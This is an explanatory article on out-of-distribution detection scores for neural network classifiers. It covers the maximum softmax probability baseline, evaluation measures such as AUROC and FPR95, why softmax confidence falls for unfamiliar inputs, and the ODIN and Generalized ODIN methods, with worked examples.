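# Softmax confidence and logit-based scores for out-of-distribution detection

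## Classifier outputs, unfamiliar inputs and how detection is measured

An image classifier assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes chosen before training, even if the picture belongs to none of them. A network trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle will give one of those ten labels to a photograph of an apple, sometimes with a high probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the predicted digit had an average probability of 91%.

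Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognizing unfamiliar inputs so that the system can withhold its answer or hand the case to a person. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017 and says detection is needed because most models are trained under the closed-world assumption that every later input will come from the same distribution as the training data. Its example is a food classifier to which users upload selfies. Some remedies retrain the network or add a second model. Post-hoc scores avoid this extra work by computing one number per input from an already trained network's outputs, or from the layer just before them.

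### From activations to probabilities

A neural network passes an input x through a series of layers. The last layer but one produces a list of feature values, the penultimate activations h(x). The final layer multiplies this list by a matrix of learned weights W and adds a list of learned offsets b:

z = W h(x) + b

The result has one entry per class. These raw numbers are the logits, and they can take any value, including negative ones. Softmax then converts them into probabilities. With K classes, the probability of class i is

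p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

In *DAVIS* (2026), a paper on a recent post-hoc score, the whole chain fits on one line as Softmax(Wh(x) + b).

Softmax exponentiates the K logits, which makes them all positive, then divides each by their sum, so the results always add up to 1. There is no "none of these" class, so all the probability goes to the known classes, and the largest probability can never fall below 1/K. For unfamiliar inputs it is usually well above 1/K, because the exponential function magnifies gaps between logits. A lead of 4 between two logits, for example, becomes a ratio of about 55 to 1 between their probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute many overconfident predictions to the fast growth of the exponential function.

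Suppose a classifier has three classes, in the order dog, cat and horse. Input A is a clear photograph of a dog, B is a photograph of a bicycle, and C shows a real animal that could be a dog or a cat.

| Input | Logits | Softmax probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A, familiar and clear | (10, 6, 2) | 0.9817, 0.0180, 0.0003 |
| B, unfamiliar | (5, 1, −3) | 0.9817, 0.0180, 0.0003 |
| C, familiar but ambiguous | (9, 9, 1) | 0.4999, 0.4999, 0.0002 |

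A and B get exactly the same probabilities because each logit of B is the matching logit of A minus 5. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c), since exp(z_i + c) = exp(c) · exp(z_i). This factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Softmax therefore depends only on the differences between logits, not on their overall level.

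Any score computed only from the softmax output, such as the maximum softmax probability, must therefore treat the dog and the bicycle alike. It will also assign the ambiguous animal lower confidence than the bicycle. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) describe the general problem as a loss of information, in which different patterns of logits collapse into similar probabilities. The pair A and B is an extreme case, though. With CLIP, a model that matches images to text, they found that familiar images tend to have a higher top logit and lower remaining logits than unfamiliar ones. This difference widens the gaps between logits, so softmax preserves at least part of it.

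Softmax has one adjustable setting, the temperature T, a positive number that divides all the logits before the exponentials:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

Training normally uses T = 1. A larger T shrinks the gaps between logits and flattens the probabilities. At T = 10 the logits of A become (1, 0.6, 0.2), and its probabilities become roughly 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predicted label does too. Changing the temperature doesn't separate A from B, because their logits still differ by a constant, which is 5/T instead of 5.

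### Which inputs count as unfamiliar

An input is in-distribution (ID), or familiar, if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar, if it comes from a different one. This definition alone would make almost every new input unfamiliar, because no camera in use reproduces the training distribution exactly. Researchers therefore distinguish two ways in which inputs can change.

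One kind of shift is semantic shift, the arrival of new classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines it formally as the case where the training and test data have no labels in common. The other kind is covariate shift, in which the images look different but the relation between an image and its correct label stays the same, so P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives an example of each. A bicycle is a new class for a system that never learned the concept. Driving at night is a covariate shift because the categories are the same as by day, though the system may perform worse.

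Most benchmarks test only whether a detector catches new classes. They count covariate-shifted inputs as familiar because, as *COOkeD* (2025) explains, the classifier should be able to label them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a large standardized benchmark, gives the example of a blurry image of a dog, which the classifier should still recognize as a dog.

This is a decision about what the classifier is for, and it does not follow from the word "distribution". Zhang and colleagues also give a mathematical definition, under which a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the reference distribution has practically none. Read literally, that would also cover heavily blurred images of dogs if the training set held only sharp ones. Yang and colleagues accept that some applications should treat such inputs as OOD. For instance, a cautious medical imaging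 system may reject every scan that departs from its training data, even if the scan shows a known disease.

New classes also differ in how far they lie from the old ones. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. For a classifier trained on it, a photograph of an apple is near-OOD because the class is new but the image shows a single object, much as the training images do. A handwritten digit is far-OOD because its meaning and its low-level appearance both differ. Far-OOD inputs should be easier to detect because they differ in both ways, but this also makes success on them hard to interpret. A detector that responds mainly to appearance will reject the digit, but it will also reject a blurry photograph of a dog, even though dog is one of the training classes. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) documents this weakness in the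 leading methods of its time.

For ImageNet, a photo collection whose standard version has 1,000 varied classes, Zhang and colleagues found it ambiguous to sort unfamiliar datasets by meaning. They instead labeled datasets "near" or "far" by how well existing detectors did on them, with "near" meaning harder. A finding that detectors do worse on near-OOD ImageNet data is therefore partly a result of how the datasets were labeled.

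### A score and a threshold

A detector uses a score S(x), with larger values meaning more familiar inputs, and a threshold λ. It accepts x if S(x) ≥ λ and rejects it otherwise. (Some papers reverse the sign, so that larger values mean less familiar inputs.) The detector can err by rejecting a familiar input, which is a false alarm, or by accepting an unfamiliar one. Raising the threshold produces more false alarms and fewer wrong acceptances.

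In theory, the best possible score is the ratio between the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs at the point x. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) bases this on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. When a detector thresholds this ratio, no other score catches more unfamiliar inputs at the same rate of false alarms. But nobody knows the density of the unfamiliar inputs before they arrive, and a classifier's outputs carry no information about it. The ideal score for detecting handwritten digits may be mediocre for detecting apples, and no single post-hoc score can be ideal for every distribution of unfamiliar inputs.

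### Measuring the ranking

To test a score, researchers run it on two collections of held-out inputs, one familiar and one unfamiliar, and compare the numbers. Take four of each:

- familiar: 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.60
- unfamiliar: 0.97, 0.70, 0.50, 0.40

The usual summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, with a tie counted as half. In the example, four familiar and four unfamiliar inputs form 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. The familiar score of 0.99 is higher than all four unfamiliar scores, 0.95 and 0.90 are each higher than all but the 0.97, and 0.60 is higher than two. The familiar input therefore scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 75%. A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 50%.

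The curve behind the name comes from sliding the threshold down through the scores and recording what the detector accepts.

| Threshold | Familiar accepted | Unfamiliar accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.95 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.90 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.60 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.40 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Plotting the familiar share against the unfamiliar share, over all thresholds, gives the curve, and the area beneath it is again 75%.

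FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, describes a single point on that curve. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) defines familiar inputs as the positives. FPR95 is then the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. With only four familiar inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all four, so the threshold is 0.60. The unfamiliar inputs with scores of 0.97 and 0.70 also pass, so FPR95 is 2/4 = 50%.

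FPR95 depends strongly on the lowest-scoring familiar inputs. If the familiar input that scored 0.60 had scored 0.45 instead, the AUROC would fall from 12/16 to 11/16, about 69%, while FPR95 would rise from 50% to 75%. The ranking of two scores can therefore depend on which measure a paper prioritizes.

A second problem with FPR95 is that papers differ on which inputs count as positives. Zhang and colleagues count unfamiliar inputs as positives, and so does *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on detection in graph data. FPR95 is then the share of familiar inputs rejected when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. In the example, catching all four unfamiliar inputs takes a threshold above 0.97, which also rejects three of the four familiar ones, so the same eight scores give an FPR95 of 75% instead of 50%. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC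 & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, pointed out this inconsistency and found that some papers never state which class they treat as positive. The AUROC is unaffected, because exchanging the two classes and reversing the sign of the score does not change which pairs are ranked correctly.

### Why a good ranking does not give a threshold

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring all eight numbers in the example leaves the count at 12 out of 16, but a threshold of 0.60 would now reject a familiar input that it used to accept, because that input's score has dropped from 0.60 to 0.36. A detector that gives every familiar input 0.501 and every unfamiliar one 0.500 has a perfect AUROC but leaves almost no room for placing a threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated detectors with matching AUROCs to show how much this room can vary. In one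 with an AUROC above 95%, a slightly misplaced threshold would either flag many familiar inputs or miss a large share of the unfamiliar ones.

They also tested ODIN, a score that modifies the softmax probability, on a real network trained on CIFAR-10. Using one threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images, they ran the detector on three unfamiliar datasets: Tiny ImageNet (200 classes, mostly objects), LSUN (scenes) and SVHN (photographed house numbers).

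| Unfamiliar dataset | AUROC | Unfamiliar images accepted at the fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.1% | 4.3% |
| LSUN | 97.9% | 11.4% |
| SVHN | 89.9% | 50.9% |

Hendrycks and Gimpel suggested, while calling the scale debatable, that an AUROC of 80 to 90% is good and anything higher is excellent. The SVHN result is at the top of the "good" range, yet the detector still misses half of the house-number images. The threshold keeps false alarms at 5% as long as the familiar data stay the same, but it doesn't control the share of unfamiliar inputs that are missed, which here varies twelvefold across datasets. The detector did worst on SVHN, even though Zhang and colleagues class it as far-OOD for CIFAR-10 and so supposedly easier to detect than Tiny ImageNet, which they class as near-OOD.

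The same gap appears outside image classification. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on systems that learn by trial and error. Some detectors separate normal from anomalous scores well, but their scores are slow to cross the threshold calibrated for deployment.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) lists choosing a threshold as a challenge of its own. The choice also depends on how often unfamiliar inputs occur, which neither AUROC nor FPR95 accounts for. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector with an FPR95 of 50% accepts 95% of familiar inputs and half of unfamiliar ones. It will reject about 5 unfamiliar inputs and about 50 familiar ones, so roughly nine out of ten rejections are false alarms. If half of the inputs were unfamiliar, the same threshold would reject 250 unfamiliar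 inputs and only 25 familiar ones.

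## The maximum softmax probability baseline of 2016

The simplest score to take from a softmax output is its largest entry, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

S(x) = max(p_1, …, p_K)

The baseline needs no tuning and no examples of unfamiliar inputs. The three example inputs score 0.982 (A, the clear dog), 0.982 (B, the bicycle) and 0.500 (C, the dog or cat), so C is ranked as the most unfamiliar even though it is familiar. There are two familiar–unfamiliar pairs. A ties with B, which counts as 0.5, and C scores below B, which counts as 0, so the AUROC is 0.5/2 = 25%, worse than chance.

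C's low score is still a good reason to hold C back when trying to catch probable mistakes, because the classifier has no basis for preferring dog to cat. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested how well the MSP predicts both whether a classifier has mislabeled an example and whether the example comes from a different distribution than the training data. Researchers in the neighboring field of open-set recognition had already tried thresholds on softmax probabilities. The 2016 paper added a common set of tasks and measures across images, text and speech, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) puts it near the start of OOD detection in deep learning.

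### The two tasks and their results

For the first task, Hendrycks and Gimpel split each test set into examples the classifier got right and those it got wrong. The AUROC is the probability that a random correct answer has a higher MSP than a random wrong one. It was 97% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, a similar photo collection with 100 classes. On text, it ranged from 82% for judging whether film reviews are positive to 96% for labeling parts of speech in newspaper text.

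For the second task, they ran each classifier on data from another source. They used a 40-layer residual network for the photographs, a small three-layer network for the digits, and a linear classifier for the newsgroup posts. For newspaper text and speech, they used recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. The table lists selected results, including the average MSP for the unfamiliar inputs.

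| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Average MSP on unfamiliar inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN (photographs of scenes) | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN | 56% | 91% |
| MNIST | notMNIST (characters in printed typefaces) | 92% | 85% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 held-out newsgroups | 65% | 75% |
| Newswire | Tweets | 81% | 80% |
| Newswire | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |
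| English speech | Chinese speech | 64% | 85% |

The paper describes the in-distribution examples in these comparisons once as the correctly classified test examples and once as all test examples. Leaving out the misclassified examples would make the score look better at detection, since they tend to have a low MSP. The effect is small for CIFAR-10, where the classifier gets 5% of test images wrong, but it could be larger for CIFAR-100, where it gets 21% wrong.

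The newsgroup test comes closest to what later papers call near-OOD, because the held-out posts differ from the training posts only in subject. That closeness alone can't explain the MSP's weak AUROC of 75% on this test, because the MSP reached 92% and 95% on two tests that Hendrycks and Gimpel built from Reuters news stories in the same way, by holding out subjects.

The weblog result is less clearly a failure. Hendrycks and Gimpel marked these examples as unusually close to the training data. A noun in a weblog is also still a noun, so by the convention of most current benchmarks this is a covariate shift, and the detector should accept the input. The product reviews they ran through the film-review classifier (AUROC 95%) are a covariate shift too, because they are still either positive or negative. The 2016 tests therefore mix new classes with known classes in a changed style, and a high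 AUROC is desirable only for an application that needs to reject both.

### A poor probability that still ranks inputs

The digit classifier gives random noise an average probability of 91%, which is badly wrong as a measure of confidence. Most real digits score even higher, though, so the AUROC on the same noise is 90%, meaning that a real digit outscores a noise image in about nine pairs out of ten. The newsgroup classifier gives unfamiliar posts an average of only 65%, but it separates them from familiar posts less well because many familiar posts also score low.

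The paper's central distinction is between reading the probability on its own, which is misleading, and comparing it with the probabilities of correctly classified familiar examples, which is often enough to detect an error or an unfamiliar input. A cutoff of 0.9 might reject many familiar newsgroup posts and accept most of the noise given to the digit classifier, so it doesn't mean "accept when 90% sure".

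Hendrycks and Gimpel ran two experiments on speech mixed with background noise from places such as airports and restaurants. In the first, they used the MSP of a recurrent network to distinguish noisy speech from clean speech, with an AUROC of 98 to 100%. They had to leave out the "blank" symbol, which this kind of network predicts with high confidence at most moments. In the second, they used a different network that classifies short stretches of sound, and the AUROC fell to 75% for airport noise and 68% for restaurant noise.

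The noise had more than doubled the first network's errors, but it raised the second network's error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that the softmax output held little useful evidence in the second case because the noise hardly affected classification. Other differences between the two networks may also have contributed. Still, the results fit the idea that the MSP measures how hard an input is to classify, and that it detects unfamiliar inputs to the extent that they are hard.

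To use more of the information inside the second network, Hendrycks and Gimpel attached a component that reconstructs the input and trained a small "abnormality module" on clean and artificially distorted examples. This raised the average AUROC from 80% to 97% but required extra training, which post-hoc scores avoid.

### Why unfamiliar inputs tend to score lower

None of this explains why a network trained only on animals and vehicles should be less confident about a scene. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) examined this question in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. They distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from overlapping classes (input C), from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge (input B). Published AUROCs for softmax confidence on unfamiliar data mostly lay between 75% and 99%, whereas a score with no information about epistemic uncertainty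 should have an AUROC of 50%. These results are evidence against the claim, made in many papers, that softmax can express only aleatoric uncertainty.

Their explanation starts from the geometry of the last layer. Let w_i be the row of the weight matrix W that belongs to class i. If the offsets b are negligible, the logit for that class is

z_i = w_i · h(x) = ‖w_i‖ ‖h(x)‖ cos θ_i

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and θ_i is the angle between the activations h(x) and w_i. A large logit therefore needs a long activation vector that points roughly in the class's direction. For the MSP to flag an unfamiliar input at the usual threshold, its activations must lie closer to a boundary between classes than those of 95% of the training data.

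Training tends to leave a lot of space near those boundaries. Under some simplifying assumptions, Pearce and colleagues proved that the training loss is lowest when the vectors w_i have equal length and are spread evenly, so that the angle θ between any two satisfies cos θ = −1/(K − 1). For three classes, the angle is 120 degrees. Each class then forms a tight cluster along its own vector, with wide regions of low confidence between the clusters. The trained networks they measured came fairly close to this arrangement, although related classes, such as dog breeds, were closer together.

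To test whether the arrangement matters, they froze the last layer of a small network in several configurations and trained the rest on three MNIST digits. Every version classified about 99.5% of test digits correctly, but only the evenly spread layer and a normally trained one gave a high AUROC on clothing images from Fashion-MNIST.

The ideal arrangement also rules out the exact tie between A and B. Evenly spread vectors of equal length add up to zero, so the logits of every input must also add up to zero, but A's logits sum to 18 and B's to 3. Real networks only approximate the ideal, so the overall level of their logits can vary somewhat.

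Even a well-arranged last layer cannot separate out unfamiliar inputs that land inside the class clusters. Pearce and colleagues argue that the earlier layers usually prevent this by acting as a filter. Training tunes them to features that distinguish the known classes, such as the strokes of a digit. An unfamiliar image usually lacks many of these features or combines them oddly, so its activation vector tends to be shorter and to match no class direction well.

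A shorter activation vector has the same effect on softmax as a higher temperature. If there are no offsets, halving A's activations turns its logits from (10, 6, 2) into (5, 3, 1), and its MSP drops from 0.982 to 0.867. The effect of a poor match in direction depends on how the last layer's class vectors are arranged. Pearce and colleagues show that a poorer match lowers the MSP when these vectors are evenly spread, at least for two, three or very many classes. They also give a counterexample with a bad arrangement, where three class vectors point up, left and right. Turning an activation vector from "right" to slightly below it makes the match worse but raises the MSP from 0.665 to 0.700, because the vector also turns away from "up".

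To check the filtering more exhaustively, they trained a network on digits shrunk to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels and fed it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence for each digit were noisy but had recognizable features of that digit. They also found that deeper networks separated MNIST from Fashion-MNIST better, even after accuracy had stopped improving. This may partly explain why the shallow digit network of 2016 gave noise such high probabilities, though nobody has tested that directly.

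Later work found the same shrinking activations. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied eight datasets and found that predictions drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data. For a classifier, this constant is close to the class frequencies in the training data, so the MSP falls towards 1/K when the K classes are equally common. In the networks they examined closely, the signal from unfamiliar inputs faded in the later layers until the fixed offsets dominated the output. But many of their test inputs were rotated, noisy or drawn versions of known classes, so the mechanism that helps the MSP detect new classes also lowers it for altered images that the classifier should accept.

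### Where the explanation stops

Filtering fails when an unfamiliar input happens to have features that the network uses to recognize a known class. Pearce and colleagues trained a network on three Fashion-MNIST classes, including ankle boots, and it consistently labeled handwritten digits as ankle boots with high confidence. *COSTARR* (2025) connects this kind of failure to the "familiarity hypothesis" of Dietterich and Guyer (2022), which holds that scores based on logits or softmax reject an unfamiliar input when familiar features are missing, but tend to miss one that has unexpected features.

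Pearce and colleagues then estimated how much of the lost performance comes from the softmax layer and how much from earlier layers. They trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar data. The MSP averaged an AUROC of 87.7%, and entropy, which uses all the probabilities, averaged 88.4%. They also fitted a density model that scores an input by how common its penultimate activations are in training. Any improvement this model makes over entropy must come from information that the activations contain but the softmax score loses. They attributed the remaining gap to familiar and unfamiliar inputs producing the same activations.

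| Training data | AUROC of entropy | Recovered by the density model | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 3.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

(The paper prints 0.7 for the last CIFAR-10 entry, but its other figures give 10.7.)

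On average, overlap accounts for more of the loss than the softmax layer does, but the datasets differ. For the two grayscale datasets, most of the loss occurs in the softmax layer, and a better score could recover it. For CIFAR-100, nearly all of the loss comes from overlap, and no score computed from the same activations could recover it. The overlap figures are probably too high, because any error in the density model counts as overlap.

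Networks pre-trained on ImageNet did far better, with an average AUROC of 99.0% for the MSP. But that experiment also used a different architecture and five very dissimilar datasets, including satellite images, flowers and tissue samples, so the improvement can't be attributed to pre-training alone.

This explanation covers only part of the problem. Pearce and colleagues tested unrelated datasets whose training classes barely overlap, and they warn that softmax confidence may work less well on other kinds of unfamiliar data. They also leave out adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network, and Kang and colleagues found that the drift towards a constant does not occur for these inputs. The explanation also concerns only the order of the probabilities, so it doesn't show that their values can be trusted.

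Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, still call the MSP the canonical baseline, but newer scores usually beat it. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that, on ImageNet, the MSP averages an AUROC of 81.6% over five unfamiliar datasets, compared with 84.0% for the energy score and 84.3% for the maximum logit. The MSP and the energy score tie at 72.1% on SSB-hard, a set of closely related new classes.

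## ODIN: temperature scaling and a perturbed input

In 2017, Liang and colleagues proposed two changes to the MSP that leave the trained network as it is: a much higher temperature and a small alteration of the image itself. They called the result ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks". For an image x, it works as follows:

1. Run x through the network to get its logits.
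2. Divide the logits by a large temperature T, usually 1,000, and compute the top softmax probability S(x; T).
3. Compute the gradient of log S(x; T) with respect to the input. For every pixel value, this gives the direction and rate at which a change would alter the score.
4. Move each pixel value by a small fixed step ε in the direction that raises the score: x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x; T)).
5. Run x̃ through the network and accept x as familiar if S(x̃; T) is above the threshold.

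The predicted label still comes from the original image, so accuracy doesn't change. Step 4 adapts a known attack in which an adversary shifts pixels to lower the probability of the correct class. ODIN instead shifts them to raise the probability of the class the network already predicts, so it doesn't need the correct label.

ODIN takes two forward passes and a backward pass for the gradient, while the MSP takes one forward pass. If a backward pass takes at least as much computation as a forward one, ODIN needs at least three times the computation per image. In *IGEOOD*, Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022) distinguish a "black-box" ODIN, which uses temperature alone and needs only the logits, from a "grey-box" ODIN, which adds the perturbation and also needs the network's parameters.

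### What a large temperature does

Let Δ_i be the gap between the largest logit and the logit of class i. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the largest exponential gives

S(x; T) = 1 / [exp(−Δ_1/T) + … + exp(−Δ_K/T)]

When T is much larger than the gaps, exp(−Δ_i/T) is close to 1 − Δ_i/T. The K gaps add up to K times the difference between the largest logit and the mean logit, so

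S(x; T) ≈ (1/K) · [1 + (largest logit − mean logit)/T]

K and T are the same for every input, so the score ranks inputs by how far the top logit exceeds the mean logit. This difference is 10 − 6 = 4 for the clear dog (A), 5 − 1 = 4 for the bicycle (B), and about 2.67 for the ambiguous animal (C). At T = 1000 their scores are 0.3347, 0.3347 and 0.3342. A and B tie at any temperature, and C still scores lowest, so the AUROC stays at 25%.

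A higher temperature changes how much each of the other classes counts. At T = 1 the exponential gives most of the weight to the runner-up, while at T = 1000 all classes count about equally. Take a dog that looks a little like a cat and nothing like a horse, with logits (10, 7, 0), and an unfamiliar object with logits (10, 6, 6). The unfamiliar object scores higher at T = 1, 0.965 to 0.953, but the dog scores higher at T = 1000, 0.3348 to 0.3342.

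Liang and colleagues saw this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-10. For one photograph of a dog, the "cat" logit was close to the largest logit, while the vehicle logits were far below. An image from Tiny ImageNet had one large logit, with the others close together. More generally, among images with the same average gap, the in-distribution ones tended to have more uneven gaps. The next term of the expansion, which contains the squared gaps, lowers the score of images with uneven gaps, and a large T makes that term negligible. Raising T beyond about 100 improved detection little, and Liang and colleagues proved that the detection error approaches a constant as T goes to infinity.

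The resulting numbers all lie just above 1/K. Salehi and colleagues point out that, unlike calibrated probabilities, they may no longer be meaningful as measures of confidence. Calibration uses a much lower temperature, chosen to make probabilities match the share of correct answers. The ranking of images by ODIN score still tracks how hard they are to classify. With a threshold that accepted 80% of CIFAR-10 test images, the network labeled 98.5% of the accepted images correctly but only about 82% of the rejected ones.

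### Why familiar inputs should gain more from the perturbation

For a small step, the change in the score is approximately

log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε · ‖∇ log S(x; T)‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Each pixel contributes ε times its own slope, and the signs in step 4 ensure that every contribution is positive. An input therefore gains more if its score responds more steeply to its pixels.

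Liang and colleagues expected familiar inputs to gain more because they measured steeper gradients for CIFAR-10 images than for most unfamiliar datasets. The difference remained when they compared images with the same softmax score. However, they observed this only in particular networks and did not prove that training must produce it.

The perturbation can also separate inputs that no temperature could. A and B have the same gaps between logits, but the network may respond differently to changes in their pixels. If the step raised A's lead over its mean logit from 4 to 5, and B's from 4 to 4.5, their scores at T = 1000 would be about 0.3350 and 0.3348. Too large a step makes detection worse, probably because the approximation becomes inaccurate. The best ε was often 0.0014, which is about a third of one level on a 256-level brightness scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

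### The 2017 results

The tests used DenseNet and Wide ResNet, two standard image networks, trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The unfamiliar images came from Tiny ImageNet and two scene collections, LSUN and iSUN, along with random noise. Liang and colleagues either cropped or shrank the Tiny ImageNet and LSUN images to fit the networks' 32 × 32 pixel input. They also split CIFAR-100 into 80 training classes and 20 unfamiliar ones.

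| Training data and network | Unfamiliar images | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, ODIN | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% | 95.3% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 38.9% | 23.4% | 92.9% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 67.8% | 17.3% | 83.0% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 82.2% | 44.3% | 70.4% | 90.7% |
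| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| 80 CIFAR-100 classes, DenseNet | The other 20 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% | 76.6% | 77.8% |

The fall from 34.7% to 4.3% in the first row became the paper's headline result. The size of the fall depends heavily on the network, and almost a quarter of the same images still passed with Wide ResNet. The improvement also nearly disappears when the unfamiliar images are new classes from the same photo collection. For the 20 held-out classes, the parameter search gave T = 1 on every network tested, which means no temperature scaling. Liang and colleagues showed that the logits for a held-out red pepper looked much like those for an apple, a class the network had been trained on.

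The ODIN paper plots the effects of temperature scaling and input perturbation separately, and a side experiment gives numbers for DenseNet on CIFAR-10. Tuning on cropped LSUN images selected T = 1000 and ε = 0, so the results with those settings appear to show the effect of temperature alone. The last column uses settings tuned on cropped Tiny ImageNet, which include the perturbation.

| Unfamiliar images | FPR95, MSP | Temperature alone | Temperature and perturbation |
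|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 40.7% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3% | 8.1% | 13.8% |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| iSUN | 37.2% | 12.6% | 6.3% |

On this network, temperature scaling accounts for most of the improvement. The perturbation roughly halves the remaining misses on the resized sets and iSUN, but it makes detection worse on cropped LSUN.

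### Tuning with unfamiliar images

Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's temperature T and step size ε separately for each unfamiliar dataset. They set aside 1,000 of its images, tried ten temperatures and 21 step sizes, and kept the combination with the lowest FPR95. They then tested on the remaining images. A deployed detector has no such sample of the inputs it will face, and this kind of tuning tends to make any method look better than it is. Settings tuned on one dataset usually worked nearly as well on the others, but these datasets were much alike. They did not include the SVHN house numbers, half of which passed a fixed ODIN threshold in a later test by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues.

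In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) tuned ODIN without unfamiliar data. They fixed T at 1,000 and chose the ε that gave familiar validation images the highest average score after the perturbation. This follows the reasoning behind ODIN, because a perturbation that greatly raises familiar scores should also widen the gap between them and unfamiliar scores. The search needs no class labels and tries only six values of ε.

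The table shows their results converted to FPR95. Hsu and colleagues took the figures for tuned ODIN from a 2018 paper by Lee and colleagues that used the same DenseNet design.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | MSP | ODIN, tuned on unfamiliar images | ODIN, tuned on familiar images | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 52.6% | 7.6% | 48.1% | 4.2% |
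| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 59.5% | 13.8% | 51.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 77.7% | 57.4% | 40.6% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 81.1% | 29.4% | 64.7% | 23.0% |

On CIFAR-10, ODIN loses almost all of its advantage without the unfamiliar images. Its AUROC was lower than the MSP's on all five Tiny ImageNet, LSUN and iSUN sets. Tuning can't explain the whole gap, because on CIFAR-100 with resized Tiny ImageNet, the version without unfamiliar data did better than the tuned one. Differences between the trained networks must matter too. The 48.1% is also an average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 16 points.

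### A divisor learned from familiar data

Generalized ODIN also replaces the fixed temperature. Hsu and colleagues start from the observation that an ordinary classifier estimates the probability of a class on the assumption that the input is familiar. By the rule for conditional probability,

P(class | familiar, x) = P(class and familiar | x) / P(familiar | x)

For an unfamiliar input, both terms on the right should be small, for instance 0.09 and 0.1, but their ratio gives a high confidence of 0.9. Hsu and colleagues therefore define each logit as h_i(x)/g(x) and compute both parts from the penultimate activations. g(x) acts as a temperature that the network computes separately for each input. Once the network is trained with the usual loss, the detector discards g(x) and uses the largest h_i(x) as its score. In the version they recommend, h_i(x) is the cosine of the angle between the activations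 and a learned vector for class i.

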